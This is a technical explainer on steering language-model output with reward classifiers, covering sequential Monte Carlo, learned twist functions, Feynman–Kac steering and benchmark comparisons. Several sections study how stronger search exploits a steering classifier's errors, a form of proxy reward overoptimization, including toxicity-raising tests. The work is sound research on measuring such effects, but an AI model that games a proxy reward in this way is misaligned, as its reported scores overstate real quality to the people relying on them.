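Zhao and colleagues saw the same difference when they tried to generate stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. When they drew whole stories from the base model and weighted them at the end, they generally got none above the threshold. With the same base model and a learned ψ for resampling, they got samples close to the exact distribution once they used many particles.

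Resampling also costs variety, since copies share everything written before the split. Samplers often limit the loss by resampling only when the weights have become very uneven. The usual measure is the effective sample size, 1 / Σ Wᵢ², where the Wᵢ are the weights scaled to sum to one. It equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. A typical rule is to resample when it falls below N/2. (An appendix by Singhal and colleagues gives the rule the other way round, skipping the step when the value is low, which is probably a slip.)

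Singhal and colleagues measured the loss of variety on images, using the same algorithm with four particles. The average squared distance between the four images, in the space of an image-recognition model, was 0.348 for independent samples, 0.173 with steering at λ = 1, and 0.091 with steering at λ = 10. This loss matters less to a user who wants one text per run. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues compared texts across separate runs and found that 71% of word pairs were distinct with ordinary SMC, against 74% with best-of-n.

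### Scoring a prefix

For a left-to-right model, the main difficulty is estimating ψ, because the sampler needs a forecast for a text that stops mid-sentence and most classifiers were trained on finished texts.

One solution is to use only rewards that need little forecasting. According to Singhal and colleagues, *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) uses only rewards computed within a fixed look-ahead window. Zhao and colleagues likewise say the method uses information from the current token or a few tokens ahead. This works well for banning certain words, because a violation shows up immediately, but less well for toxicity, because a story can be harmless until its last sentence.

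A short window can still give the right final distribution. The base model in the earlier example opens its replies equally often with "Honestly", after which 10% end cleanly, and "Thanks", after which 90% do. If a sampler starts 100 particles, 50 with each opening, and detects a curse only when it appears, about 5 of the "Honestly" particles and 45 of the "Thanks" particles would survive to the end. These match the two openings' shares of the base model's clean replies. But half the particles start with an opening that rarely leads to a clean ending, and with only four particles the result would depend heavily on chance.

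### Learned twist functions

Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to supply ψ, which they call a twist function because it bends the base model's distribution over prefixes. The ideal twist is F(s), the same average of exp(λ r(x)) over possible endings that would make a token-level sampler exact. Any constant multiple works equally well, because the weights are ratios. F also obeys a recursion,

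F(s) = Σ_v p(v | s) · F(sv)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens v. The prospects of a prefix are the average of the prospects one token later.

The twist can do more than weight the particles. It can also choose their next tokens. Zhao and colleagues draw v with probability proportional to p(v | s) · ψ(sv), which is a token-level reweighting rule of the same form as FUDGE. The particle's weight is then

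Σ_v p(v | s) · ψ(sv) / ψ(s)

and doesn't depend on which token came out. The sum on top is the total by which a token-level method divides its probabilities and which it then throws away. SMC keeps it as a weight, so a particle that has run into a dead end, where every continuation looks poor, loses out to the others. That is the correction that FUDGE and DExperts lack. If ψ were exactly F, the recursion would make every weight equal to one and a single particle would be an exact draw.

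Choosing the last token by the exact rule would require running the classifier for every token in the vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues instead choose it with a learned approximation, then use the final weight to correct for the difference between the approximation and the real score.

In the test with the 99% threshold, using the forecast to choose each token gave near-exact samples with orders of magnitude fewer particles than drawing from the base model. Resampling then neither helped nor hurt, because the forecast had left little for it to correct.

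Zhao and colleagues train the twist ψ by comparing two sets of prefixes, one from texts that follow the target distribution and one from the distribution that the current twist implies. Training raises ψ on the first set and lowers it on the second until the two distributions match at every length. When they have no exact samples of the target, they generate texts with the current sampler and weight them by the real classifier score. They chose an objective that heavily penalises the twist for missing any prefix the target includes, hoping this would stop poor early forecasts from pruning texts that would have ended well. Generation uses only the values of ψ, although training uses gradients.

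They compared several ways to train the twist by drawing single texts, without resampling, and measuring the KL divergence from the target. For toxic stories with the exponent at 1, the divergence was 1.11 nats with their contrastive method, 3.24 with FUDGE's classification loss, and 0.98 with PPO, a standard algorithm for fine-tuning the model itself. For one-star product reviews, it was 0.55 with the contrastive method, 1.01 with FUDGE's loss and 1.04 with PPO. On a third task, filling in text before a given continuation, the contrastive method scored 23.93 nats and three alternatives did better, the best scoring 13.27, so no training method was best on all three tasks. These figures measure distance from the distribution that the classifier defines, so they would be just as small if the classifier were wrong.

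Training a twist gets harder as the target gets rarer. *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) measured how often rejection sampling accepted a story, using the same story model and toxicity classifier. At λ = 1 it accepted 0.99% of stories, and the accepted stories had an average toxicity score of 0.38. At λ = 10 the average rose to 0.91, but the sampler accepted only 0.06%. A twist whose training starts with samples from the base model therefore gets almost no useful examples.

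They address this by moving the base model toward the target distribution in stages. They train a twist, generate stories with SMC, fine-tune the language model on those stories, and train a new twist for the fine-tuned model. Without a correction, each round would apply the reward again, so they keep the target distribution fixed by multiplying the reward factor by p(x) / p′(x), where p is the original model and p′ is the fine-tuned one.

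The first round reduced the distance between the target and the twist-guided proposal from 7.97 nats to 7.03, and the second reduced it only to 7.02. At λ = 1, Zhao and colleagues had measured 1.07 nats in the same direction with the same prompt, so even the refined sampler remains far from the λ = 10 target when it uses a single particle. Kim and colleagues generated their test stories with 50 particles. They measured success with the classifier that defined the target, so it is unclear how much of the gain a second classifier would confirm. The method also changes the language model's weights, so swapping the classifier requires retraining.

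### Rollouts in place of training

F is an average over endings, so a sampler can also estimate it by generating some. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this without training anything. It has the model generate several continuations, called rollouts, from a given prefix and averages the resulting reward factors. The scorer then evaluates longer text, which is closer to what it was built for.

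Rollouts can require many more tokens than generating the texts. If eight particles have reached token 20 of 100 and each gets eight rollouts to the end, a single round of weighting takes 5,120 extra tokens, compared with 800 for eight complete texts.

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues therefore use rollouts sparingly. Their main algorithm generates text in blocks and weights the particles by the rewards earned so far, without looking ahead. After resampling, it proposes new last blocks for duplicated particles with low rewards. It uses rollouts to estimate how well the old and new versions are likely to score, then accepts or rejects each rewrite by a Metropolis–Hastings ratio. The rewrites also restore some of the variety that copying removes. The rollouts stop after a set number of blocks, so the estimate does not include rewards that arrive later.

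A Metropolis–Hastings step normally leaves the particles' distribution unchanged because it has the same target as the rest of the sampler. Here, the block stage sharpens the base model's probabilities one token at a time, while the rewriting stage sharpens the probability of the whole text. Because these targets differ, the usual argument doesn't directly apply, and the case for combining the stages is mainly that it worked on programming, mathematics and science questions. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues did not test toxicity, where the reward is a classifier's score, which is harder to check than a program or a sum.

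### Feynman–Kac steering

A diffusion language model makes forecasting easier because it predicts every position at every step. Singhal and colleagues use these predictions in Feynman–Kac steering. Here a particle is a whole passage at some stage of completion. The steps count down from x_T, which is all masks or noise, to the finished text x_0.

At each step t the sampler weights a particle by a potential G_t, a positive number that can depend on everything the particle has been through so far. The potentials have to satisfy one condition:

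G_T · G_{T−1} · … · G_0 = exp(λ r(x_0))

If they do, the particles approach the tilted distribution as their number grows. Many sets of potentials satisfy the condition, and they differ in when they apply the reward. For example, setting every potential except the last to one gives no guidance until the text is complete.

Write r_t for the intermediate reward, an estimate of the final reward made at step t. Singhal and colleagues consider three kinds of potential.

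- The difference potential is G_t = exp(λ(r_t − r_{t+1})), which favours particles whose estimate has just risen. Successive terms cancel, as in the SMC weights above. The starting value r_T is left over, but it is a constant if every particle begins as the same row of masks.
- The max potential is G_t = exp(λ · the highest estimate so far).
- The sum potential is G_t = exp(λ · the sum of all estimates so far).

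The max and sum potentials count the same good estimate again at every step, so their product would be far too large or too small. The last potential corrects this by dividing exp(λ r(x_0)) by the product of all the earlier ones. The correction is complete with unlimited particles, but with only four it can reweight just the particles that remain and can't restore one that the sampler dropped thirty steps earlier.

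### One resampling step

Suppose the aim is positive sentiment, with λ = 1 and r = log p, where p is the classifier's probability that the finished text will be positive. Four particles have estimates of p of 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20, which become 0.01, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.20 after one more denoising step. Because the reward is a logarithm, the difference potential is the new probability divided by the old one, which gives weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 1.

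The other columns show each particle's share of the total weight under the three rules, assuming that no earlier estimate was higher. The sum potential includes only these two steps.

| Particle | p before | p after | Difference weight | Share, difference | Share, max | Share, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 11% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 22% | 6% | 0.9% |
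| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 | 44% | 29% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 22% | 59% | 88% |

The difference potential favours particle 3, which has improved, over particle 4, which has the best score. When particle 4's score first rose to 0.20, its weight rose too, and resampling gave it extra copies on average. Increasing its weight again when its score hasn't changed would count the same advantage twice. The max potential does this, and the double counting is corrected only at the end.

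With so few particles, the result depends heavily on chance. Four draws miss particle 4 37% of the time with the difference potential and 3% of the time with the max potential. A user who wants one high-scoring text might reasonably prefer the max potential, even though it follows the tilted distribution less closely at intermediate steps.

At λ = 10, the setting in most of these experiments, every weight is raised to the tenth power. Particle 3's difference weight becomes 1,024, which is 99.8% of the total. Under the max potential, particle 4 has 99.9% of the total. Either way, the next generation will almost certainly be four copies of one particle, chosen based on a single estimate. If the classifier scored that particle wrongly, no other particle is left to replace it.

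The difference potential has a weakness when the reward is capped, because a particle that reaches the cap early can't improve further. Singhal and colleagues compared the potentials on images, using a capped reward. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 and four particles, the average score for following the prompt was 0.616 with the max potential, 0.578 with the difference potential and 0.569 with the sum. However, the max potential could leave the particles less varied than the difference potential did. All their text experiments used the difference potential, so it is unclear whether the ranking would be the same for toxicity.

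They also resample only at intervals, since one denoising step changes little. With MDLM they ran 1,000 steps and resampled every 20. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues ran 50 steps and resampled at every step.

### Where the intermediate reward comes from

Singhal and colleagues describe three sources for r_t. The one that needs the least computation is to complete the passage from the model's current prediction and run an ordinary classifier on the result. For MDLM, this means filling each masked position with a token drawn from the model's probabilities for that position. Because the tokens are drawn independently, neighbouring words may not fit together early in the process, and the classifier then scores garbled text unlike its training data.

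A second option is to complete the unfinished passage several times and combine the scores, which makes the estimate less dependent on any single completion. With MDLM, Singhal and colleagues used four completions for each unfinished passage by default and 16 in an improved version.

The third approach is to train a classifier for unfinished states. They did this for SSD-LM, a diffusion model that works on continuous values representing tokens. They ran the steering classifier on a large collection of web text and took 26,000 passages it rated toxic and 26,000 it rated non-toxic. They added noise to each passage, had SSD-LM predict the original, and fine-tuned the classifier to assign that prediction the same label it had given the original. They trained separate versions for three stretches of the denoising process.

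Both the extra guesses and the trained classifier raised the measured toxicity rate. But the labels came from the steering classifier, so both methods improved the prediction of that classifier's output. If it mislabels a harmless kind of sentence as toxic, better predictions help the sampler find such sentences earlier.

How one combines several guesses also matters at high λ. Singhal and colleagues give the formula

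r_t = log( average of exp(r) over the guesses )

and multiply r_t by λ afterwards. With r = log p, this averages the probabilities first and then raises the average to the power λ. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues average exp(λ r), which raises each probability to the power λ first. Only their version estimates F, the ideal twist.

The order can reverse the ranking of two particles. Suppose the first has four guesses that score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second has four that all score 0.5. At λ = 10, the formula of Singhal and colleagues gives the second particle about 165 times the weight of the first, while the formula of Yadala Chanchu and colleagues gives the first about 89 times the weight of the second. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues' formula gives the right result for the tilted distribution, which depends mostly on the best endings. But the first particle's weight then comes almost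 entirely from one guess, so it depends on whether the classifier was right to score that text at 0.9.

### Nested samplers

In the procedures so far, the base model proposes each diffusion particle's next step, and the reward is applied only afterwards. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues call this bootstrap SMC. When high-scoring text is rare, most of the proposed steps are poor and the particles' weights become very uneven.

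One alternative is to try several next states and keep the best, which is how Singhal and colleagues describe soft value-based decoding (Li and colleagues, 2024). In its recommended form, the method amounts to best-of-n at every step, and it aims for the highest-scoring text instead of the tilted distribution.

Nested SMC also tries several next states, but keeps track of the probabilities. For each of N particles, the sampler draws M candidate successors from the base model and gives each an inner weight, ψ(candidate) / ψ(current state). It then picks one candidate with probability proportional to its inner weight, and sets the particle's weight to the average of the M inner weights.

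Suppose a particle has ψ = 0.10 and its four candidates have 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.35. Dividing by 0.10 gives inner weights of 0.5, 1, 1 and 3.5. The sampler picks the last candidate with probability 58%, whereas bootstrap SMC would have proposed it 25% of the time. The particle's weight is the average, 1.5, whichever candidate the sampler picks. Under bootstrap SMC, the weight could have been anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5, depending on the draw. Averaging makes the weight a steadier measure of how promising the particle is, so the sampler loses fewer good particles because of one bad step.

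The fully adapted version draws the candidates for every particle before deciding which particles to copy, and the decision takes the average inner weight into account. Each copy then picks its own successor from the parent's candidates, so two copies of a strong particle can differ immediately. In the plain nested version, they stay identical until each draws its own candidates. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues found the clearest advantage for full adaptation when the classifier scored 300 tokens, the longest stretch they tried.

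Drawing the candidates adds little work for the language model, because one run already gives the probabilities for every position, so Yadala Chanchu and colleagues treat samplers with the same N as using equal compute. But the classifier's share of the work can grow considerably. If each candidate gets its own K = 4 guesses, then N = 8 and M = 8 require 256 classifier calls per step and 12,800 over 50 steps, compared with 1,600 for bootstrap SMC. Each call takes little compute, but it also gives the sampler another chance to find a text that the classifier overrates.

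### A missing denominator

An earlier algorithm of the same name appears in a tutorial by Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues report that it mistakenly weights a candidate by ψ(candidate) alone, without dividing by ψ(current state).

Leaving out the denominator doesn't affect the choice among one particle's candidates, because they all share it, but it does distort comparisons between particles. In the four-particle example, the weights would be 0.01, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.20 instead of 0.5, 1, 2 and 1. The intermediate estimates no longer cancel between steps, so the product of the weights contains all of them as well as the final reward. A particle that stayed at 0.20 would gain a factor of two over one that stayed at 0.10 at every step, or about 10¹⁵ over 50 steps. The max and sum potentials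 also count estimates repeatedly, but their last potential divides out the repetition. This weighting has no such correction, so adding particles brings the sampler closer to the wrong distribution.

In experiments by Yadala Chanchu and colleagues, the average estimated reward rose during generation with the corrected weights but not with the uncorrected ones. The algebra shows that the uncorrected target is wrong, but it doesn't by itself explain the flat rewards, since weighting by ψ alone also favours high-scoring particles. The rewards may have stayed flat because the sampler commits to a single particle very early, when the estimates are still mostly noise.

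### Returning the highest-scoring particle

SMC ends with N finished texts, and the user usually wants one. Zhao and colleagues pick a text at random with probability proportional to its final weight, which gives an approximate draw from the tilted distribution. Singhal and colleagues instead return the text with the highest score in their experiments on text quality, and they describe the settings for their toxicity experiments as similar.

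Returning the highest-scoring particle adds a best-of-N choice on top of the sampler. If eight particles were independent draws from the tilted distribution, the best one would on average score higher than eight-ninths of that distribution. In practice, particles share ancestors, which weakens the effect, but the output still leans toward high scores more than λ indicates.

The image experiments give some idea of how much resampling helps. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, a single unsteered image had an average reward of 0.234, and the best of four had 0.800. With steering at λ = 10, the average over all four particles was 0.811, and the best of them had 0.927. Most of the gain came from resampling, and choosing the best particle at the end added about 0.12.

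The effect of adding particles also depends on how the sampler chooses its final output. If it picks a particle at random, a larger N brings the output closer to the tilted distribution for the chosen λ, and once it is close, more particles make little difference. If it returns the top-scoring particle, a larger N keeps pushing the output past that distribution, toward the text the classifier rates highest.

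## Benchmark comparisons and the second classifier

Most comparisons between these samplers are automatic. A toxicity classifier grades the text, a language model measures its perplexity, and people read a few examples at most. This makes it easy to test many methods and settings, but the grade is only a classifier's score, and some experiments use the same classifier to steer the text and to grade it.

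### The usual test

The standard prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. Some prompts are toxic themselves, while others are harmless but can still lead a model to generate toxic text.

Deng and Raffel followed the protocol Liu and colleagues used for DExperts. They sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and scored them with Perspective, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

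Both measures depend on the worst text in a batch, so they rise with batch size. If every continuation independently had a 1% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be 22% with 25 continuations per prompt and 10% with ten. Figures from papers that use different numbers of continuations therefore aren't comparable, and the risk to a user who sees a single text is much lower than either figure.

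Two further measures check for side effects. Perplexity, usually under GPT-2-XL, is a proxy for fluency. Distinct-n, a proxy for variety, is the number of different n-token sequences divided by the length of the text. For example, "The dog saw the dog" has five words, three of them different, so its distinct-1 is 60%.

Repetitive text can score better on both toxicity and perplexity. In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) tested beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and uses no classifier, on the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. Compared with ordinary sampling, it lowered the toxicity probability from 37.25% to 17.25% and the perplexity from 12.18 to 8.00, the best perplexity in their comparison. They attributed this to degenerate, repetitive text, which a count of distinct n-grams would reveal.

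### Detoxification results

DExperts and RAD were both tested by steering GPT-2 Large. Perspective's scores change over time, so Deng and Raffel rescored the output of all the earlier methods before comparing them with RAD. RAD gave a better trade-off between toxicity and fluency than PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and the other methods that change only the generation procedure. It also had the lowest expected maximum toxicity of all the methods compared, including those that retrain the language model. Raising β, the weight on the reward, lowered toxicity further but reduced fluency somewhat.

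In this comparison, RAD's own reward model steered the generation and a separate model, Perspective, scored the results. The two models are not fully independent. RAD's reward model was trained on labelled comments released by Jigsaw, which also runs Perspective, so it may have picked up some of the same labelling patterns.

The overlap was closer in Deng and Raffel's sentiment test, which used 10,000 prompts. The judge was a classifier trained on SST-2, a set of labelled sentences from film reviews, and RAD's reward model had also trained partly on SST-2. RAD did not use the judge itself, but it roughly matched two competing methods, PPO and Quark, that had used the judge to train the language model.

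Best-of-n is a strong baseline for detoxification. Ahmed and colleagues took 200 toxic and 200 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and sampled ten continuations of up to 25 tokens for each. Best-of-n lowered the toxicity probability from 37.25% (149 prompts) to 2.75% (11 prompts) and raised perplexity from 12.18 to 15.46. Nine of the 11 remaining prompts were toxic. Best-of-n returns a flagged text only if every candidate is flagged, so the model probably rarely produced unflagged text for these prompts.

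Ahmed and colleagues used the steering classifier both to select the texts and to grade them, and they defend this by treating it as the "ground truth" for the attribute. If the classifier misses a toxic text, best-of-n can select that text and the evaluation will then count it as clean. The fall to 2.75% is good evidence that best-of-n finds text the classifier scores as low in toxicity, but it doesn't measure how much of that text people would find toxic.

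The paper's own method, SConE, uses the classifier's gradient to estimate how texts similar to a sampled continuation would score. It left only one of the 400 prompts with a flagged continuation. Its advantage was larger when the aim was to raise toxicity. On the non-toxic prompts, SConE reached 88%, while best-of-n, which had few toxic candidates to choose from, reached 37%. However, SConE's toxic text had a higher perplexity over all the prompts, at 23.87 against 13.97 for best-of-n.

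Lee, Kim and colleagues tested detoxification on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters, in *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Through Iterative Refinement* (2025). Their sampler, IterRef, repeatedly masks part of an unfinished passage, rewrites it, and uses the reward to decide whether to keep the change. They chose the 15 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts and generated 20 texts for each. With four times the computation of ordinary generation, IterRef brought the share of texts classified as toxic below 10%. At that budget and above, it outperformed best-of-n and Feynman–Kac steering.

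Lee and colleagues noticed that it often did this by continuing the text as if the toxic opening were a quotation from someone else. Sometimes that is a real improvement, since reporting an insult is different from making one. But the offensive words are still there, and a reader may object to them as much as before. Lee and colleagues did not report using a second toxicity classifier for this test, and even that might be affected by quotation marks in the same way.

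### Two classifiers on the same text

Singhal and colleagues raised toxicity with one classifier, here called the steering classifier, and also graded the results with a second, holdout classifier that the sampler never used. The steering classifier is a RoBERTa model for English, and the holdout is a larger multilingual model. They generated 20 continuations of 50 tokens for each of 15 prompts and averaged the results over three random seeds.

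The table gives the share of MDLM's texts that each classifier flagged. "More guesses" means 16 trial completions of each unfinished text instead of four.

| Sampler | Steering classifier | Holdout classifier | Holdout minus steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1.9% | +1.6 |
| Best-of-4 | 2.2% | 6.7% | +4.5 |
| Best-of-8 | 3.7% | 10.8% | +7.1 |
| 4 particles | 23.0% | 29.0% | +6.0 |
| 4 particles, more guesses | 37.0% | 40.2% | +3.2 |
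| 8 particles | 53.4% | 48.3% | −5.1 |
| 8 particles, more guesses | 64.7% | 51.7% | −13.0 |

The steering classifier flags less text than the holdout in the first row and more in the last. Going from best-of-8 to four particles added 19.3 points on the steering classifier and 18.2 on the holdout, so the holdout gain was 94% as large. That ratio fell to 80% for the next gain, then 49%, and 30% for the last. Better search kept raising the steering score, but less and less of the increase carried over to a classifier that the sampler hadn't used.

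A difference in strictness can't produce this pattern by itself. If both classifiers ranked texts in the same order and the holdout only had a lower threshold for toxicity, it would flag every text that the steering classifier flagged, so its rate could never be lower. But in the last row, at least 13% of the texts must be toxic according to the steering classifier and non-toxic according to the holdout. One would expect this if the sampler were finding the steering classifier's mistakes.

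The gap isn't proof, though, because its size and even its sign depend on each classifier's cutoff. The sampler pushes the steering score as high as it can, so a text might get 0.99 from the steering classifier and 0.45 from the holdout. Lowering the holdout's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4 would remove that disagreement even though the text is the same. A fairer comparison would first set the cutoffs so that both classifiers had the same false positive rate on text labelled by people.

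Nobody labelled the steered texts, so we don't know which classifier was wrong when they disagreed. The holdout classifier may have missed insults that the steering classifier caught. The two may also share mistakes, because some of the same researchers worked on both. If so, the gap would understate the problem.

The table suggests that the steering classifier overstates the gain. Singhal and colleagues summarise their result as an increase from 0.3% to 64.7%, about 216-fold, whereas the holdout rate rose from 1.9% to 51.7%, about 27-fold. Perplexity stayed between 74 and 86 throughout, so it did not reveal the discrepancy. The holdout rate rises in every row, so the table also does not show reward hacking in the strict sense, which requires the true reward to fall.

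SSD-LM, the other diffusion model, had almost equal rates on the two classifiers, at 39.0% and 38.0%, when it used eight particles and a classifier trained on unfinished text. With four particles and classifier gradients, it reached 55.6% on the steering classifier and 56.3% on the holdout, so a high steering score doesn't always come with a gap. MDLM's text has a much higher perplexity than SSD-LM's, and classifiers may disagree more about garbled text, but no experiment tested this explanation.

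SSD-LM also gives the most direct comparison with a gradient method. Plain gradient guidance reached 22.6% on the holdout with a perplexity of 40.3. Sampling with eight particles and no gradients reached 29.7% with a perplexity of 23.9, close to the unsteered model's 23.2.

With only 15 prompts, all these rates are less certain than the number of texts suggests, because texts from the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them were 0.1, 300 texts would carry about as much information as 103 independent ones. Generating 900 texts from the same prompts would raise the equivalent number only to 130, and the standard error on a rate of 50% would still be 4.4 points. Chance could explain a 5-point gap between two classifiers on the same texts, but it would be an unlikely explanation for a 13-point gap.

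### Nested samplers under the same check

Yadala Chanchu and colleagues repeated the toxicity test with nested samplers, using the same base model, the same two classifiers and 15 prompts. With four particles, eight candidate successors for each and four guesses per candidate, nested SMC reached 39% on the steering classifier and its fully adapted version reached 40%, against 25% for ordinary SMC. They report 2.2% for best-of-n. Their figures for best-of-n and the unsteered model are identical to those of Singhal and colleagues, who used shorter texts and 20 times as many denoising steps. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues may have reused those figures, in which case best-of-n was tested under somewhat different conditions from the nested samplers.

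With eight particles, the correctly weighted samplers had a higher steering rate than holdout rate in every setting, by 3 to 20 points. The table shows the nested samplers with eight candidates per particle.

| Sampler, 8 particles | Steering, 4 guesses | Holdout, 4 guesses | Steering, 16 guesses | Holdout, 16 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SMC | 57% | 48% | 67% | 59% |
| Nested | 70% | 56% | 74% | 59% |
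| Nested, fully adapted | 68% | 60% | 74% | 59% |

With four guesses, most of the improvement also appeared on the holdout. With 16, the nested samplers gained seven points on the steering classifier and nothing on the holdout. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues suggest that the fully adapted version is less sensitive to the steering classifier's quirks, because it often does better on the holdout at a similar steering rate. The results with four guesses support this, but those with 16 mostly don't.

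Small differences in these results deserve little weight. For nested SMC with eight particles, four candidates and four guesses, one table gives a steering rate of 59% and another gives 70%, with a holdout rate of 56% in both. The larger effects are more convincing. For example, the incorrectly weighted version of nested SMC reached 3% to 30% on the steering classifier, well below the corrected version at the same settings.

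The claim that the nested samplers perform better at equal compute rests on a compute count that excludes classifier calls. Lee and colleagues count a classifier call the same as a run of the diffusion model. That seems more accurate here, since MDLM is about as small as a standard RoBERTa classifier.

By this count, ordinary SMC with eight particles and four guesses uses 40 units per step, while nested SMC with four particles, eight candidates and four guesses uses 132. Ordinary SMC also did better, with 57% on the steering classifier and 48% on the holdout, compared with 39% and 31% for nested SMC. For someone trying to limit classifier calls, adding particles looks like the better first step.

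All three samplers did worse when the classifier scored longer text. Between 50 and 300 tokens, the steering rate fell from 57% to 29% for ordinary SMC, from 70% to 30% for nested SMC, and from 68% to 47% for the fully adapted version. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues say the rate falls because early guesses about a long passage are less reliable, so the sampler copies and drops particles based on worse information. These figures are only steering rates, so they don't show whether the gap to the holdout also changes with length.

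### Steering fluency with a trigram model

The toxicity classifiers are neural networks, and nobody knows exactly which texts they score wrongly. A trigram model is a weak reward with a known defect. It predicts each token from only the two before it, so it can't measure a sentence's coherence over longer spans.

Singhal and colleagues used a trigram model and four particles to steer SSD-LM toward better text. They compared the result with GPT-2 Medium, which has the same number of parameters. The acceptability score in the table comes from a classifier trained on sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical.

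| Model | Perplexity | Acceptability | Distinct unigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-LM, unsteered | 23.2 | 68.3 | 46 |
| SSD-LM, trigram reward | 14.1 | 77.4 | 41 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 14.1 | 87.6 | 54 |

With steering, SSD-LM matched GPT-2 Medium on perplexity but closed only a little under half of the gap in acceptability. SSD-LM's output already had less variety of words than GPT-2 Medium's, and steering widened that difference.

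This is probably because common phrases score well under both the trigram model used as the reward and GPT-2-XL, which measured the perplexity. GPT-2-XL uses far more context, but a familiar three-word phrase still lowers its perplexity. It therefore shared part of the reward model's bias despite being a different model, and a second toxicity classifier might likewise share the bias of the first.

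Some of the difference from GPT-2 Medium comes from the sampling settings, not the reward. Singhal and colleagues restricted SSD-LM to a much narrower set of probable tokens at each step than GPT-2 Medium, which tends to lower both perplexity and variety. This can't explain the change from the first row to the second, because the restriction was the same in both. The weak reward did help, since acceptability rose by nine points, but as with toxicity, the measure closest to the reward overstated the improvement.

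The pattern also appears when the acceptability classifier is the reward. SSD-LM's acceptability rose to 95.7, well above GPT-2 Medium's 87.6, while its perplexity fell only to 17.4. On MDLM, the trigram reward reduced perplexity from 85.3 to 40.3, while steering with GPT-2 itself reduced it only to 49.0. Acceptability with the trigram reward rose only from 28.9 to 37.0, still far below GPT-2 Medium's 87.6.

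### More effective search without a second classifier

In the toxicity-raising test on MDLM, Lee and colleagues found that IterRef needed four units of computation to match the reward that Feynman–Kac steering reached with 32. Most of the benefit seems to come from rewriting the same text repeatedly. On LLaDA-8B, one round with 32 candidates produced 3.3% toxic text, while eight rounds with four candidates each produced 54.0%. Thirty-two rounds with one candidate each produced 34.3%, so having some choice among candidates also helped.

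A holdout classifier would be most useful here if stronger search finds more of a classifier's mistakes, but Lee and colleagues did not report one for toxicity or sentiment. For fluency, they steered with GPT-2 Small and graded with GPT-2-XL, a larger model from the same family.

In one of their published examples, MDLM, steered toward positive sentiment, continued "The president" with a sentence that calls the president of the country "one of the most exciting things I've done in my life". The sentence is positive but makes no sense. One example is little evidence of how often this failure happens, and a second sentiment classifier would probably rate the sentence as positive too.

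### Small models and short prompts

MDLM has fewer than 200 million parameters, SSD-LM has 355 million, and even LLaDA-8B is small by current standards. Deng and Raffel tested the largest models, applying RAD to LLaMA models with up to 65 billion parameters, and found that it still reduced toxicity. But nobody has compared steering and holdout classifiers on a model of that size. Larger models write more fluent text, which might leave the sampler fewer garbled passages to exploit, but their text might also exploit the classifier in subtler ways.

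The two-classifier tests use 15 short, neutral prompts, such as "The book" and "Once upon a time". They are useful for checking whether a sampler can produce toxic text without a toxic prompt, but they don't resemble a conversation with an assistant, where toxicity often depends on what the user said earlier.

Singhal et al. and Yadala Chanchu et al. also compared the classifiers only in experiments that raised toxicity. The detoxification experiments on Llama-3.2 and LLaDA-8B had no holdout classifier to detect toxic text that the steering classifier scored as harmless.

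## What the mathematics says when the reward is wrong

Benchmarks compare one imperfect classifier with another. In a mathematical model, one can instead assume that the true reward is known and derive how it changes as selection gets stronger. The conclusions depend on assumptions about the classifier's errors, and those assumptions are hard to check on real text.

### The winner's curse

Suppose a classifier scores 16 texts that are all equally good, and its scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sampler keeps the text with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the winning score is too high by 0.18 on average, even though the classifier's errors average zero.

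Selection can still improve the true reward despite this overestimate. Suppose the texts do differ in quality, and that true quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of the winner's lead is then real and half is error. The best of 16 texts scores 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.25 of those are real. With 1,000 texts, the lead grows to 4.6, of which 2.3 are real. The score overstates the gain at every n, but the true reward keeps rising. It falls only if the errors are distributed in a particular way.

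### Best-of-n over proxy percentiles

Rank everything the base model could write by proxy reward, and let u be the share of that output that a given text outranks. A text drawn at random is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. All n texts in a batch land below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's position has the density

n · uⁿ⁻¹

At n = 16, this makes texts at the very top 16 times as likely as under the base model, and texts at the median about 2,000 times less likely. The density also gives the KL divergence from the base model. The average of log(n · uⁿ⁻¹) under this density is log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u, which is −1/n. So

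KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Divergence grows only logarithmically with n, so a large increase in sampling looks small when researchers plot results against KL.

The formula is exact when scores vary continuously and never tie. Text is discrete, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is then an upper bound. For example, if the base model can produce only two texts, with equal probability, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets. For long passages, where each possible text is very improbable, the formula is usually close.

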